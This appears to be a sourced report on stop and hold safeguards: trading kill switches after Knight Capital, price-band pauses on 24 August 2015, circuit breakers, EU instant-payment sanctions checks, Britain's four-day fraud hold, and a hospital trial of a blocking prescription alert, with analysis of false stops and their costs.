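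Financial checks have to come before an order reaches the market. Knight ran several checks on customers' orders before they reached SMARS, and its monitoring screen showed positions after the trades had happened, but it had no adequate check between SMARS and the exchanges, where the extra orders appeared. One control inside SMARS limited the price of orders, but it did not apply to orders that arrived before the market opened and were meant for the opening auction, so it did not cover the 212 orders. The SEC suggested that Knight could have compared the orders leaving SMARS with those entering it, which would have caught the fault even if no one knew what Power Peg was.

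Knight knew how to build an automatic stop, since one of its trading groups had strategies that shut down when they exceeded limits on profit and loss. Knight also had a warning in October 2011, when a desk mistakenly used test data to quote prices in live trading and lost nearly $7.5 million. The company changed the system involved but did not consider whether its other systems could send mistaken orders too.

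The rule leaves each broker to decide where to set its limits. A low limit stops a runaway program early but also blocks unusually large legitimate orders. If the $2 million limit on Knight's account had been automatic, it might have stopped ordinary business fairly often, because the account collected unmatched trades from many sources. A firm could reduce this problem by using one limit to alert staff and a higher one to cut off orders. In 2013 Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle the case, which the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the rule.

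### The European kill function

The European Union's standards for firms that trade by algorithm, known as RTS 6, have applied since January 2018, and Britain kept them after leaving the EU. Article 12 requires a firm to be able to immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders at any or all of the venues it trades on. The firm must also be able to identify which algorithm, and which trader, desk or client, is responsible for each order, so it can cancel some orders and leave the rest. Knight's staff could not tell where the positions were coming from, so they would have had to choose between cancelling everything and searching for the source.

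Cancelling orders does not reverse completed trades, of which Knight had more than 4 million, or prevent a program from sending new orders a moment later. A firm therefore also has to shut down the algorithm and deal with whatever it has already bought or sold. Suppose a firm buys £10 million of one company's shares and plans to offset the risk by selling shares in a similar company. If it cancels everything after the purchase but before the sale, it is left in a more dangerous position than if it had finished. An AI agent that halts after three of five steps may do the same.

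Article 14 of RTS 6 treats shutdown and fallback as parts of one business continuity plan. It requires a firm to have a policy for using the kill function, arrangements for shutting down an algorithm without causing disorderly trading, and another way to manage its outstanding orders and positions.

A firm whose systems have failed may be unable to use its own kill switch, so the companion regulation for trading venues, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017), requires each venue to have a kill function too. The venue must be able to cancel a member's orders if the member asks because it cannot cancel them itself for technical reasons, if the order book contains mistaken duplicates, or if the venue or a regulator has suspended trading.

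### How a price-band pause works

Controls inside a firm cannot protect investors from a sudden fall that no single firm caused. On 6 May 2010, in what traders call the flash crash, the prices of many US securities collapsed and recovered within a very short time. The exchanges then introduced pauses for single stocks, and in April 2013 they began replacing these with a system of price bands named "limit up-limit down". Gerig and Murphy (2016), in *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*, describe how it worked that year:

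1. Each security has a reference price, based on its average price over the past five minutes.
2. Trades may take place only within a band around that price. The band was 5% either way for large companies and the more heavily traded funds, and 10% for most other securities. Both widths doubled for the first fifteen minutes of the day and the last twenty-five.
3. If the best price that sellers are asking falls to the bottom of the band, or the best price that buyers are offering rises to the top, a 15-second clock starts.
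4. If the price is still there when the 15 seconds are up, trading in that security pauses on every exchange for at least five minutes.

The 15-second wait prevents many false stops. Over 90% of the episodes in which a security reaches the edge of its price band end in less than five seconds, according to the SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving the Eighteenth Amendment* (2019), which made the bands permanent. A security therefore keeps trading when one large order briefly exhausts the available buyers and pushes the price to the edge of its band.

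### The morning of 24 August 2015

On Monday 24 August 2015, after markets abroad fell, US investors rushed to sell as soon as trading opened. The largest fund tracking the S&P 500, an index of 500 large US companies, opened 5.2% below Friday's close. It was down 7.8% by 9:35, but by 9:40 it had risen above its opening price.

*Equity Market Volatility on August 24, 2015* (2015), an analysis by SEC staff, counted 1,278 trading pauses that day, as InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* reported. Of these, 1,058 were in 327 exchange-traded products. About 80% of exchange-traded products had no pauses.

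Most exchange-traded products are exchange-traded funds (ETFs). An ETF holds a basket of shares or other assets, and its own shares trade on an exchange. Its price normally stays close to the value of its basket because trading firms profit from any gap. If the ETF costs $95 and the shares in its basket are worth $100, a firm can buy the ETF and sell the shares. This pushes the two prices together, but the firm must know what the shares are worth and be able to sell them.

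The NYSE opens some stocks partly by hand on volatile days. On the morning of August 24, 2015, it had opened only 38% of its S&P 500 companies by 9:35, though other exchanges were already trading their shares, according to the SEC staff's summary, reprinted in Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*. Trading firms withdrew from exchange-traded funds, and the number of fund shares on offer near the current price fell by more than 90% compared with a normal opening. When trading in a fund was then paused, nobody could buy it while it was cheap. Novick, De Jesus and colleagues (2015) argue in *US Equity Market Structure*, a paper from the fund manager BlackRock, that the pauses impaired the trading that keeps the funds' prices in line with the stocks they hold. BlackRock issues many such funds, so it had an interest in blaming the market's rules.

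The late openings cannot fully explain why funds fell below the value of their baskets. A large fund that tracks the Nasdaq 100 index holds no NYSE-listed shares, and all of its companies opened on schedule. Yet Nadig (2015), in *Key Findings On SEC's Aug. 24 Data Dump*, notes that this fund fell as far below the value of its basket as a comparable S&P 500 fund.

Gerig and Murphy, economists at the SEC, looked for other causes. Of the 1,569 US-listed ETFs, 302 paused. In a sample of 926 ETFs, the quarter of funds with the largest jumps in trading volume were seven times more likely to pause than the quarter with the smallest. The quarter of funds whose daily returns had most closely followed the S&P 500 were 21 times more likely to pause than the quarter that had followed it least. A fund's size and usual trading volume did not predict whether it would pause.

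The link with the S&P 500 suggests why so many pauses happened at once. Each security had its own price band, but investors who wanted to reduce their exposure to the whole US market sold many similar funds together, so the pauses were not independent.

### Why prices paused on the way up

Novick and colleagues counted 773 pauses at the top of the band and 505 at the bottom, so about 60% came as prices rose. Most investors did not want trading paused during a recovery. The mechanism measured only how far a price had moved in five minutes, so it could pause a fund that was returning to its proper value.

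The way exchanges reopened securities added to the problem. NYSE Arca, an electronic exchange that lists many ETFs, restarted trading with an auction, which collects waiting orders and matches them at one price. For some securities, it allowed the auction price to differ by only 1% from the last trade before the pause.

Suppose that a fund is worth $95 but its last trade before a pause was at $80. The auction can reopen it at no more than $80.80. After 9:45 the band is 5%, so the price can rise only to $84.84 before the fund pauses again. It reopens at up to $85.69, rises to $89.97 and pauses a third time. Only after that can it get back to $95, and by then it has spent at least fifteen minutes paused, ten of them because the reopening price was too low. (These prices are illustrative.)

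The scheduled narrowing of the price bands at 9:45 also triggered stops that had little to do with any new danger. A price 8% from the reference price was allowed at 9:44 and forbidden a minute later. The exchanges later found that over 21% of all pauses and contacts with the edge of a band came in the five minutes after the bands narrowed.

Nadig inferred from the SEC staff's emphasis on pauses triggered by rising prices that the SEC might reconsider treating rises and falls alike. He welcomed the idea because most investors worry only about falls. But investors also lose money when they buy at a mistakenly high price. The later reforms kept the upper price band and focused on how trading restarts.

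### The new rules for restarting

In 2015 the exchange that listed a paused security had ten minutes to reopen it. If it didn't, other exchanges could start trading the security anyway, as the SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Notice of Filing of the Twelfth Amendment* (2016) explains. This kept pauses short, but it allowed trading to resume before there were enough buyers and sellers to set a sensible price.

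The reform that the SEC approved in January 2017 removed the ten-minute limit. Under *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving the Twelfth Amendment* (Federal Register, 2017), a pause lasts until the listing exchange has reopened the security, and nobody may trade it until it has new price bands. The exchanges also agreed on a common auction procedure, introduced in November 2017. If buyers and sellers cannot agree on a price within the permitted range, the exchange extends the auction and gradually widens the range. In the earlier example, the fund could reopen near $95 after one longer pause instead of three short ones.

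Giving one exchange sole control of the restart creates a new risk, because its systems may fail, so the rule includes a fallback. If the listing exchange reports that a technical problem prevents it from reopening a security, other exchanges may trade it once new price bands are available, at least ten minutes after the pause began. For the first 30 seconds, the bands are three times as wide as usual to reduce the chance of another pause. If a security is still paused in the last ten minutes of the day, the listing exchange skips the reopening and tries to hold its normal closing auction, so that investors who need a closing price can still get one.

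In 2019 the SEC also approved ending the wider bands in the first fifteen minutes of trading. Firms that supported the change accepted the risk of more pauses just after the opening in exchange for fewer at 9:45, when the bands had previously narrowed.

### Halting a firm, a security or the whole market

The safeguards described so far stop trading by one firm or in one security. A market-wide circuit breaker stops trading in all US shares for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% from the previous day's close. A fall of 13% causes another 15-minute halt, and a fall of 20% closes the market for the day.

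| What stops | What triggers the stop | Who may restart it |
|---|---|---|
| One firm | Its own limits or staff, or suspension by a venue or regulator | The firm, unless a venue or regulator suspended it |
| One security | A price that stays at the edge of its band for 15 seconds | The exchange that lists it |
| The whole market | A 7% fall in the S&P 500 | The exchanges that list each security, after 15 minutes |

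Stopping one firm does the least damage to everyone else, since its customers can usually go to another broker. Stopping one security leaves its investors unable to trade and makes anything linked to it harder to price, as happened with the funds. A market-wide halt avoids the confusion of some linked securities being open while others are closed, but it stops everyone from selling, including people who need the cash that day. In *Agents of change*, a Bank of England speech, Breeden (2026) asks whether faulty AI trading models call for similar market-wide controls.

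On 24 August 2015 the market-wide breaker did not trigger, partly because it relied on the published S&P 500, which used Friday's closing price for any NYSE-listed stock that had not yet opened on that exchange. The index therefore never showed a fall of more than 5.2%, while the value of the same shares at current prices fell by about 8%. The operators at Texas City had also relied on an instrument that understated the danger.

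A more accurate index might have triggered the halt, but it is unclear whether that would have helped. The fifteen-minute halt would have given the NYSE time to open more of its stocks, making the funds easier to price. But the largest S&P 500 fund began recovering within minutes of its low, and a halt would have interrupted the recovery.

### Do halts calm trading?

The evidence on price bands is mixed. The SEC's 2019 order cites a study by its own economists that found fewer extreme, short-lived price swings under the bands than under the earlier single-stock pauses, though the result depended on their method. Another SEC study found that the bands led to more pauses and cancelled trades than the earlier system among smaller and less traded securities. The SEC thought poor reference prices at the opening might explain this, and correcting those prices in 2016 reduced the number of pauses.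 Both studies compare different periods, so other changes in the market could explain some of the difference.

The market-wide circuit breaker first halted trading under the current rules in March 2020, when the S&P 500 fell by 7% on four days as the pandemic spread. On 9, 12 and 16 March the index closed lower than it had been when trading halted, finishing 12% down on 16 March. On 18 March it recovered to close about 5% down.

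These falls do not show that the halts failed. A halt is meant to give people time to assess the news, and the news that month was bad. A working group of exchanges and other market participants concluded in 2021 that the halts appeared to have calmed trading without causing harm. But exchanges run the halts, so they were partly judging their own system. Sceptics have long argued that a halt can make a fall worse, because traders who see one coming sell early to avoid being locked in. Four halts in eight trading days, all during the same crisis, are too few to settle the question.

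## Instant payments, sanctions checks and fraud holds

A market-wide halt pauses share trading for fifteen minutes, but a bank has only ten seconds to process an instant payment in euros, including any checks on the payer and recipient. The European Union (EU) found that its sanctions checks were stopping too many honest payments, so it took one of them out of the payment process. To tackle fraud, Britain allowed banks to hold suspicious payments for up to four business days.

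### Ten seconds to check a name

An instant credit transfer moves money between accounts at any hour of any day. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/886* (2024), the Instant Payments Regulation, required euro-area banks to receive such transfers from January 2025 and to send them from October 2025. A transfer works as follows:

1. The payer's bank receives the order and the clock starts, whether a person or an AI agent placed it.
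2. The bank immediately checks that it can make the payment, sets the money aside and notifies the payee's bank.
3. Within ten seconds of the start, the payee's bank makes the money available and confirms that it has done so.
4. If no confirmation arrives in time, the payer's bank restores the payer's account to its earlier state and tells the payer.

A reviewer who needs five minutes per case would take thirty times the ten-second limit, even with no queue. A payment with an unresolved doubt therefore fails, so the money stays with the payer and the payee is still waiting for it.

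Sanctions checks used to raise many such doubts. An EU asset freeze forbids banks from making money available to listed people and organisations, and many banks complied by comparing the names in every transfer with the lists. But many people share a name, and a name from another alphabet can be spelled several ways, so the software has to accept near matches or miss real ones.

According to the regulation's preamble, banks flagged "a very high number" of transfers, and the large majority turned out to involve nobody on the sanctions lists. The preamble gives no percentage, but the earlier false-stop calculation also predicts that most matches would be false, because very few payers are under sanctions. Banks could not investigate the matches in time, so they rejected the payments.

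### Checking customers instead of payments

Article 5d of the regulation requires a bank to compare all its customers with the EU asset-freeze lists as soon as a new or amended measure takes effect, and "at least once every calendar day". These checks replace checks during an instant transfer, when the two banks "shall not verify whether the payer or the payee" is on those lists.

The second part bans banks from screening each instant payment, even as a precaution. Member states must set the maximum fine for breaking Article 5d at no less than 10% of a firm's annual turnover. Because the article contains both duties, a bank can face that fine for checking too often as well as for not checking enough. Few rules in this field carry such heavy penalties for needless stops.

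Screening customers instead of individual payments works because a customer's sanctions status does not depend on any one payment. The bank can check it in advance, when staff have time to compare dates of birth. Suppose a customer shares a name with a listed person and makes 30 instant transfers a month. Screening every payment could stop his transfers 360 times a year. If the bank screens customers instead, staff can clear him once and check again only when the list or his details change.

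Several other checks remain. Banks may still act during a transfer to comply with:

- EU sanctions other than asset freezes;
- sanctions from outside this part of EU law, such as a national government's own list;
- laws against money laundering and terrorist financing.

They also have to check for fraud. Any of these checks can still cause a false match and a rejected payment. The customer in the example could avoid a false match on the EU list and then fail a check against another country's list for the same reason.

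The regulation requires another check before the time limit for the payment starts. Since October 2025, euro-area banks have had to compare the payee's name with the account number before the payer authorises a transfer. If the two almost match, the bank shows the payer the account holder's name. If they do not match, it warns that the money may go to somebody else. The payer can take an hour to decide, and can authorise the transfer despite the warning.

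### What a daily check can miss

A new sanctions measure requires an immediate check, so the gap for newly sanctioned people is shorter than the word "daily" suggests. But a large bank needs time to compare millions of customers with a new list, while an instant transfer takes only seconds. If the comparison takes an hour, a customer who hears about the sanctions before it starts has an hour to empty the account. Screening every payment left a similar gap until the bank loaded the new list, but after that it would have caught the customer's next payment.

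A bank that checks its customers against sanctions lists once a day can be late to find a match when a customer's details change. If the bank corrects a misspelt name just after the day's check, the corrected name is on a list, and nothing else prompts a check, the bank finds the match almost 24 hours later. For corrections made at random times, the average delay is 12 hours.

A mistaken clearance could do more damage, because it lasts until somebody corrects it. When banks screened both names in every transfer, the payer's bank might catch a listed payee whom the payee's own bank had missed. Now each bank relies on the other to screen its own customers. How much protection this has removed depends on how independent the two checks were. Banks using the same lists and similar matching software would often have missed the same people.

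Banks must report the share of payments they reject because of asset freezes, with figures going back to October 2022, so it should be possible to see whether false matches have fallen. The European Commission has until October 2028 to report on whether Article 5d prevents "unnecessary hindering" of instant transfers. The regulation does not require a count of payments that reached people on sanctions lists. These are much harder to count, since a bank that knew about them would have stopped them.

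### Britain's four-day hold

A bank cannot check for fraud in advance in the same way, because fraud depends on the particular payment and on what somebody has told the payer. In authorised push payment (APP) fraud, a criminal tricks the victim into sending the money. British victims lost £459.7 million in more than 230,000 such cases in 2023, according to HM Treasury's *Explanatory Memorandum to the Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024* (2024). About 98% of this fraud went through Faster Payments, the UK's near-instant system. Victims of romance and investment scams often trust the fraudster more than the bank, and the Treasury wanted to give banks time to "break the spell".

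Banks previously had to deliver or refuse most payments by the end of the next business day. *The Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024*, made by HM Treasury, added up to three business days from 30 October 2024. They cover payments in sterling within the UK that the payer initiates, so they exclude card payments. A bank may use the extra time on these conditions:

- By the end of the next business day, it has established "reasonable grounds to suspect" fraud or dishonesty by someone other than the payer.
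- It uses the delay to contact the payer or another relevant party, such as the police, and decide whether to pay.
- The delay lasts no longer than this requires, and never beyond the end of the fourth business day after the bank received the order.
- It tells the payer about the delay, the reasons and anything the payer needs to do. It must do so as soon as possible, and by the end of the next business day at the latest, unless telling the payer would be unlawful.
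- It covers any charges and interest that the customer has to pay because of the delay, even if it ends up refusing the payment.

The Financial Conduct Authority's *Guidance for firms that enables a risk-based approach to payments* (2024) explains that reasonable grounds require "an objective factual foundation", which is more than speculation but less than knowledge. Banks should consider what their fraud-detection software finds, but an unusual payment is not necessarily suspicious. The new recipient in the report's opening example would therefore give the bank a reason to ask questions, but probably not to use the longer hold.

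The regulator's draft listed specific risk factors. Many firms objected that a list would push them to delay any payment that showed one, while others wanted to keep it because they feared delays to legitimate payments. The regulator dropped the list and left more to the banks' judgement. The Financial Services Consumer Panel's *FSCP response to guidance consultation on payment delays* (2024) supported both the new power and guidance to limit its effect on legitimate payments.

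The new rules require a bank to have reasonable grounds only for holding a payment beyond the ordinary time limit, so the rules may never apply to many mistaken holds.

A hold is also worse for the payer than a rejection. When an EU instant transfer fails, the payer gets the money back within seconds and can try another way to pay. During a British hold, the payer cannot spend the money, although the Financial Conduct Authority considers that it should stay in the payer's account and earn any interest due.

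When the four days run out, the bank must pay or refuse. Some firms asked what to do if they were still suspicious but had learned nothing new. The regulator replied that a delay does not change the terms on which a bank may refuse a payment. The hold therefore gives the bank more time to investigate but may not resolve its suspicion. The regulator also told banks to pay as soon as their enquiries show that they should, and not to make a policy of waiting the full four days.

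### Who pays for fraud and who pays for delay

Three weeks before the delay power took effect, Britain began requiring firms to refund most victims of APP fraud. The requirement replaced a voluntary code and made the sending and receiving firms share the cost (Regulation Tomorrow, *Payment fraud falls by £73m following PSR reimbursement scheme*, 2026). Firms need not refund more than £85,000 and may deduct an excess of up to £100. Over the first 18 months, victims got back £316 million, or 88% of the money lost in cases the requirement covers, according to the Payment Systems Regulator (2026).

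A bank that has to refund victims may hold too many payments. Suppose the sending bank's model flags a £20,000 payment, a hold would certainly prevent any fraud, and the sending and receiving banks would otherwise split the refund equally. After the £100 excess, the sending bank would pay £9,950. If a hold costs it £20 in staff time, holding the payment saves it money whenever the chance of fraud is above about 0.2%, or 1 in 500.

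Now suppose that the delay costs an honest payer £200, which the bank does not have to refund. Counting everyone's losses, the hold is worthwhile only if the chance of fraud is above 1.1%, or about 1 in 90. Between those two figures, the bank gains from holds that do more harm than good. The reasonable-grounds test should prevent most long holds at such low odds, but it does not restrict short ones. Banks also have some reason to limit holds, since customers whose payments are repeatedly stopped may leave.

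The incentive may be too weak for very large payments. If a fraudster takes £300,000, the sending bank's half of the capped refund is £42,500, while the victim could lose £215,000. Only some banks voluntarily refund more than the cap.

The consultancy Frontier Economics evaluated the refund policy for the Payment Systems Regulator. Its *Independent evaluation of the PSR's APP scam policies* (2026) found that, before the policy, firms outside the voluntary code had generally not refunded their customers, and firms receiving stolen money had generally not contributed. The policy gave these firms a new reason to act, and one told the evaluators that the requirement was "the main driver behind the investment". Fraud rates fell most at the firms where they had been highest, which fits this explanation, though unusually high rates often fall somewhat without any change in policy.

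Firms responded mainly with more monitoring of payments and more warnings to customers. Of the 23 firms in the sample, 12 used outside suppliers to tackle APP fraud, so one supplier's fault could affect several banks at once.

In its official case for the delay power, the Treasury also counted the benefits to banks more fully than the costs to payers. *The Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024*, the Regulatory Policy Committee's (2024) opinion on the Treasury's impact assessment, reports an estimated net benefit of £87.7 million. Payment firms would save £86.3 million in refunds, and customers would avoid £1.4 million in excesses. These savings make up the whole estimate, so it includes no cost for delays to honest payments. The committee had criticised the first draft for saying too little about this risk. The Treasury added a section on it, but the committee still wanted to know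 how the risk would be monitored.

### A house purchase held by mistake

The following case is invented and its costs are illustrative. A couple are due to complete the purchase of a £300,000 house at 1 p.m. on a Friday. At 9 a.m. they send the last £20,000 to their solicitor. The bank's model flags the payment because it is unusually large and goes to a new recipient whose account details they entered only that morning. When the bank asks, they say the details came by email. Fraudsters impersonate solicitors by email, so the bank has good reason to hold the payment, but this solicitor is genuine.

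| Time | Position under the British rules |
|---|---|
| Friday, 1 p.m. | The purchase is due to complete, but the bank is still within the ordinary time limit |
| End of Monday | The bank must have paid, refused, or established reasonable grounds and told the couple about the delay |
| End of Thursday | The bank must have paid or refused |

If the bank asks the couple to ring the solicitor on a number they already had, and releases the money by 9:30, the hold costs them almost nothing. If nobody at the bank follows up and the money arrives on Thursday, the £20,000 hold delays a £300,000 purchase by six days. That delay costs the couple £1,715: £395 in interest owed to the seller at 8% a year, £600 for a second removal van and £720 for six nights in a hotel.

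The bank should refund the interest, at least for the days on which it relied on the new power. The Financial Conduct Authority interprets the rule as covering direct charges, including a third party's charge for late payment, but not wider losses such as a missed investment. The rule probably doesn't cover the hotel bill, and whether it covers the removal fee is open to argument. If the seller withdraws, the couple get nothing under the rule for losing the house. If the bank had released the money on Monday evening, they would still have missed the completion, but they probably could not have claimed even the interest under the rule.

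If the solicitor had been a fraudster, the hold would have helped the couple more than a refund, because they could have cancelled the payment and sent the £20,000 to the real solicitor that morning. A refund could have taken days, which would probably have been too late. Firms closed 83% of claims within five business days, according to a *Joint response from the Financial Conduct Authority and the Payment Systems Regulator*.

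The couple could have protected themselves by sending the money a week earlier, because even the longest hold would then have ended the day before completion. When the bank flags a payment, it could also ask when the money has to arrive, then review the most urgent cases first instead of in the order they came in.

### How many payments banks hold

Nobody appears to have published a count of the payments that British banks have held under the 2024 power, or of how many were legitimate. In an answer on Parallel Parliament's *Payments* page, a minister said that use of the power is a matter for individual firms and that the Treasury does not collect data on it. The Financial Conduct Authority expects banks to record the reason for each hold, its length and whether they later made the payment, so banks should be able to calculate the share of held payments they released. That share would be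 only a rough measure of false holds, because some released payments go to fraudsters whom customers insist on paying.

The available figure is a forecast from the Treasury's assessment, which expected 0.04% to 0.24% of payments, or between 2.7 million and 16.4 million, to raise a possible fraud alert. An earlier draft gave 16 million to 27 million because of a spreadsheet error. At five minutes each, reviewing the alerts in the corrected forecast would take between 225,000 and 1.4 million hours. Not every alert would lead to a hold, and the forecast does not show how many legitimate payments would be late.

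Figures for prevented fraud are easier to find, but they mostly cover unauthorised fraud, in which the criminal makes the payment without the customer's consent. UK Finance (2026), the banks' trade body, reports that banks prevented £1.68 billion of unauthorised fraud in 2025, or 70p in every £1 attempted. The delay power is for payments that customers make themselves, so it cannot have prevented this fraud.

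Frontier Economics found that APP fraud losses through Faster Payments fell by about 21%, or £73 million a year, after refunds became compulsory. But Neopay's *UK Finance Fraud Report 2026*, a summary of the trade body's figures, puts total APP losses at £576.4 million in 2025, up 19% from 2024.

The two figures cover different periods and count different things. Frontier compared April to December 2023 with October 2024 to June 2025 and dated each fraud by when the victim paid. For losses, it counted only claims that victims made within six months. UK Finance dates cases by when the bank closed the claim, and objects that Frontier's method misses scams that victims discover slowly. Victims of romance fraud make 9.7 payments on average before they realise they are being scammed. Frontier acknowledges it cannot yet judge long-running scams. It also found that losses through international payments,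 which the refund requirement does not cover, had risen by £39 million a year since 2023, so some fraudsters may have switched to those payments.

Frontier did not evaluate the delay power, but it found that stronger fraud controls had made some payments slower or harder to complete. It found limited evidence of wider harm and no clear sign that people were using Faster Payments less. Its evidence on these delays came from interviews with firms, consumer groups and others, not from a count of late payments.

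## The hospital trial of an alert that blocked the prescription

From August 2006 to February 2007, Brian Strom and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania ran a trial at two Philadelphia hospitals of an alert that made it nearly impossible for doctors to prescribe two particular drugs together. The alert changed prescribing far more than the hospitals' usual safeguard did. The university's ethics board still ended the trial early, because four patients had gone without a drug they needed, in most cases for one to three days. The trial recorded both how well the alert worked and which patients it delayed, whereas British banks do not publish how many legitimate payments they hold.

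### Two drugs that some patients need together

Warfarin prevents blood clots, and too much of it causes bleeding. Trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole is an antibiotic that slows the body's breakdown of warfarin, so a normal dose of warfarin can become an overdose. Bleeding is two to five times as common when patients take the two drugs together.

Doctors should avoid prescribing the antibiotic with warfarin when they can, but some patients have no good alternative. The antibiotic protects people with weak immune systems, such as some people with HIV, from a dangerous form of pneumonia. A doctor who has to prescribe both drugs can lower the warfarin dose and test the patient's blood often. A block on the combination will therefore sometimes stop a correct prescription.

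### How the trial worked

Staff at both hospitals ordered drugs by computer. Strom and Schinnar (2011), in *Evaluating Health Information Technology’s Clinical Effects*, describe what happened when a clinician in the alert group ordered one of the drugs for a patient already taking the other:

1. A window appeared and the computer refused the order. The message called the combination "completely prohibited" unless the patient urgently needed the antibiotic.
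2. A clinician who was ordering warfarin was told to stop the antibiotic, after which the warfarin order would go through.
3. A clinician who was ordering the antibiotic for an urgent need had to telephone the pharmacy.
4. The clinician could avoid the call by entering that the antibiotic was to prevent that form of pneumonia. Clinicians used this route for only seven alerts.

A hard stop blocks an order, while a soft stop shows a warning that the doctor can dismiss. The researchers called their alert a "nearly hard stop" because it had these two overrides. A press release from Penn Medicine, the university's health system, describes the overrides as deliberately inconvenient.

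The researchers randomly assigned 1,971 clinicians, comprising 1,872 doctors in training and 99 nurse practitioners. The analysis left out another ten who were eligible. The control group kept the hospitals' existing safeguard, in which a pharmacist telephoned anyone who prescribed both drugs. AHRQ PSNet, a US government website on patient safety, describes this safeguard as "a less stringent warning", which could be mistaken for a pop-up that doctors could dismiss.

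A "desired response" meant that the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes of the alert it triggered. For the control group, the researchers counted the ten minutes from when an alert would have appeared.

| | Blocking alert | Pharmacist's call |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians assigned | 985 | 986 |
| Clinicians who triggered an alert, or would have | 55 | 45 |
| Patients involved | 52 | 44 |
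| Alerts | 194 | 148 |
| Desired responses | 111 (57.2%) | 20 (13.5%) |

Strom and Schinnar write that clinicians who saw the alert were 88% less likely to reorder the drug. That figure comes from an odds ratio of 0.12 and overstates the effect. The odds of reordering were 83 to 111 in the alert group and 128 to 20 in the control group, so the share of alerts followed by a reorder was 42.8% in the alert group and 86.5% in the control group, a reduction of about half. The alert worked best in its first three months and then became steadily less effective, although the groups still differed at the end.

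### The four patients

The ethics board had at first doubted that the trial was ethical, because the alert seemed sure to work and withholding it from the control group might harm patients. The board let the trial proceed on condition that the researchers check every month for unintended effects.

Four patients in the trial missed treatment or received it late. One received the antibiotic three days late, and another, who was critically ill, never received the preventive course they should have had. The other two went without warfarin, one for a day and one for three days. The board stopped the trial on 13 February 2007, less than a month before its planned end.

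Accounts differ on whether the alert injured anyone. According to Penn Medicine's release, none of the four patients came to harm, but in Fierce Healthcare's *How hard or soft should a computerized physician order entry alert be?*, Strom said the alert "actually hurt people". The medical records support the release, since the researchers found no infection or clot that the delays could have caused. Strom may have meant that the alert exposed the patients to a risk they should not have faced, which was the board's reason for stopping the trial.

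All four delays happened even though the alert had an override. The message made an exception only for patients who urgently needed the antibiotic. It included no instructions for proceeding when a patient urgently needed warfarin as well, though a doctor could still ring the pharmacy.

After the trial, the hospitals went back to telephone calls from pharmacists. Penn Medicine reported in 2010 that about 300 patients a year still received both drugs, sometimes for good reason.

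### What the trial could not measure

The trial measured what clinicians ordered, which is only loosely linked to patients' health. If a doctor gave up on a drug that the patient needed, the trial counted that as a desired response. It may also have counted it as an undesired response when a doctor followed the message by stopping the antibiotic and then promptly reordered warfarin. This could matter a good deal, because HealthExec's *AIM Feature* reports that 78 of the 83 reorders in the alert group were for warfarin.

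The ten-minute limit may also have exaggerated the alert's benefit. A pop-up appears at once, but a pharmacist has to notice the order and reach the doctor. If the pharmacist called after 15 minutes and the doctor then cancelled the drug, the patient was just as safe, but the cancellation would not have counted.

The trial also did not show how many bleeds the alert prevented. Strom and Schinnar say that finding out would require further reviewing the records of patients who received both drugs, and that it is unclear whether the benefit outweighed the harm. The trial was probably too small to settle the question. If the combination caused an extra serious bleed in 2 out of 100 patients, a figure chosen for illustration, keeping all 52 patients in the alert group off it would have prevented about one bleed.

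Four delays are also too few to give a reliable rate. Four patients in 52 is about 8%, but that result is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 2% to nearly 20%. The researchers looked for delays that were likely or definitely due to the alert, so the trial does not show how often a pharmacist's call delayed a drug that somebody needed. The board could act without a precise rate because it already knew of four patients whose treatment the alert had disrupted.

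### Reserving the block for a few prescriptions

Hospitals have kept using blocking alerts, but some restrict them to a small share of problems. In *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied an eye, ear, nose and throat hospital in Shanghai. The hospital's software compares every outpatient prescription with rules drawn from drug labels and clinical guidelines. In 2024 it flagged 123,914 prescriptions at three levels.

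| Level | What the doctor had to do | Prescriptions flagged | Share not issued |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reminder | Nothing | 52,146 | 1% |
| Warning | Revise the prescription or give a reason | 68,341 | 54% |
| Mandatory | Revise the prescription | 3,427 | 97% |

The hospital used the mandatory level for fewer than 3% of the flagged prescriptions. It also chose which problems went into each level, so the differences between levels do not measure the effect of blocking alone. The study counts every prescription that was not issued as a success, even if the patient would have been better off with it.

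Doctors' responses also depended on the kind of problem flagged. They withdrew or changed 68% of the prescriptions flagged for a wrong dose or frequency, but fewer than 2% of those flagged because the drug did not suit the diagnosis. A doctor can correct a dose in seconds, but changing the drug means finding another treatment, and the doctor may have had a good reason for choosing the first one.

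The Shanghai system also limits how long a second opinion can delay a patient. If a doctor gives a reason for ignoring a warning while a pharmacist is online, the pharmacist has 30 seconds to respond. If they don't, the prescription goes through. Time ran out in 295 of the 1,384 cases that went to a pharmacist. If the pharmacist objects, the doctor can still insist by recording a reason. Doctors did so in 60 of 220 cases, and 58 of those prescriptions went ahead. By setting such a short limit, the hospital accepts that some bad prescriptions will get past a busy pharmacist so that patients almost never have to wait.

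Changing one rule can greatly alter the number of alerts. In April 2024 the hospital's pharmacists revised the children's dose for one nasal spray, and the number of prescriptions flagged for it rose from between two and four a month to 3,022 in May. Doctors heeded most of these alerts. But if the new rule had been wrong, the software would have interrupted thousands of correct prescriptions before anyone fixed the rule.

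Evidence on how prescribing alerts affect patients' health remains scarce. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* (Bell, Khimji and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 69 studies of both blocking and dismissible alerts. Alerts improved prescribing in 58 of the studies. Only 11 reported patient outcomes, and seven of those found a benefit, such as fewer falls or shorter hospital stays. One of the 11 found more infections after surgery, though still within acceptable limits.

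Most of the 69 studies did not meet the reviewers' quality criteria, and those with weaker designs more often found a benefit. Alerts improved prescribing in 89% of the studies that compared periods before and after a change, but in only 62% of the randomised trials. Some of the apparent benefit may therefore come from other changes at the same hospitals.

### How often clinicians dismiss ordinary alerts

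Doctors dismiss most of the alerts they are free to dismiss. A 2025 review by O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, estimated that clinicians override about 80% of drug-interaction alerts, with individual studies ranging from 55% to 96%. The review had not yet been peer reviewed.

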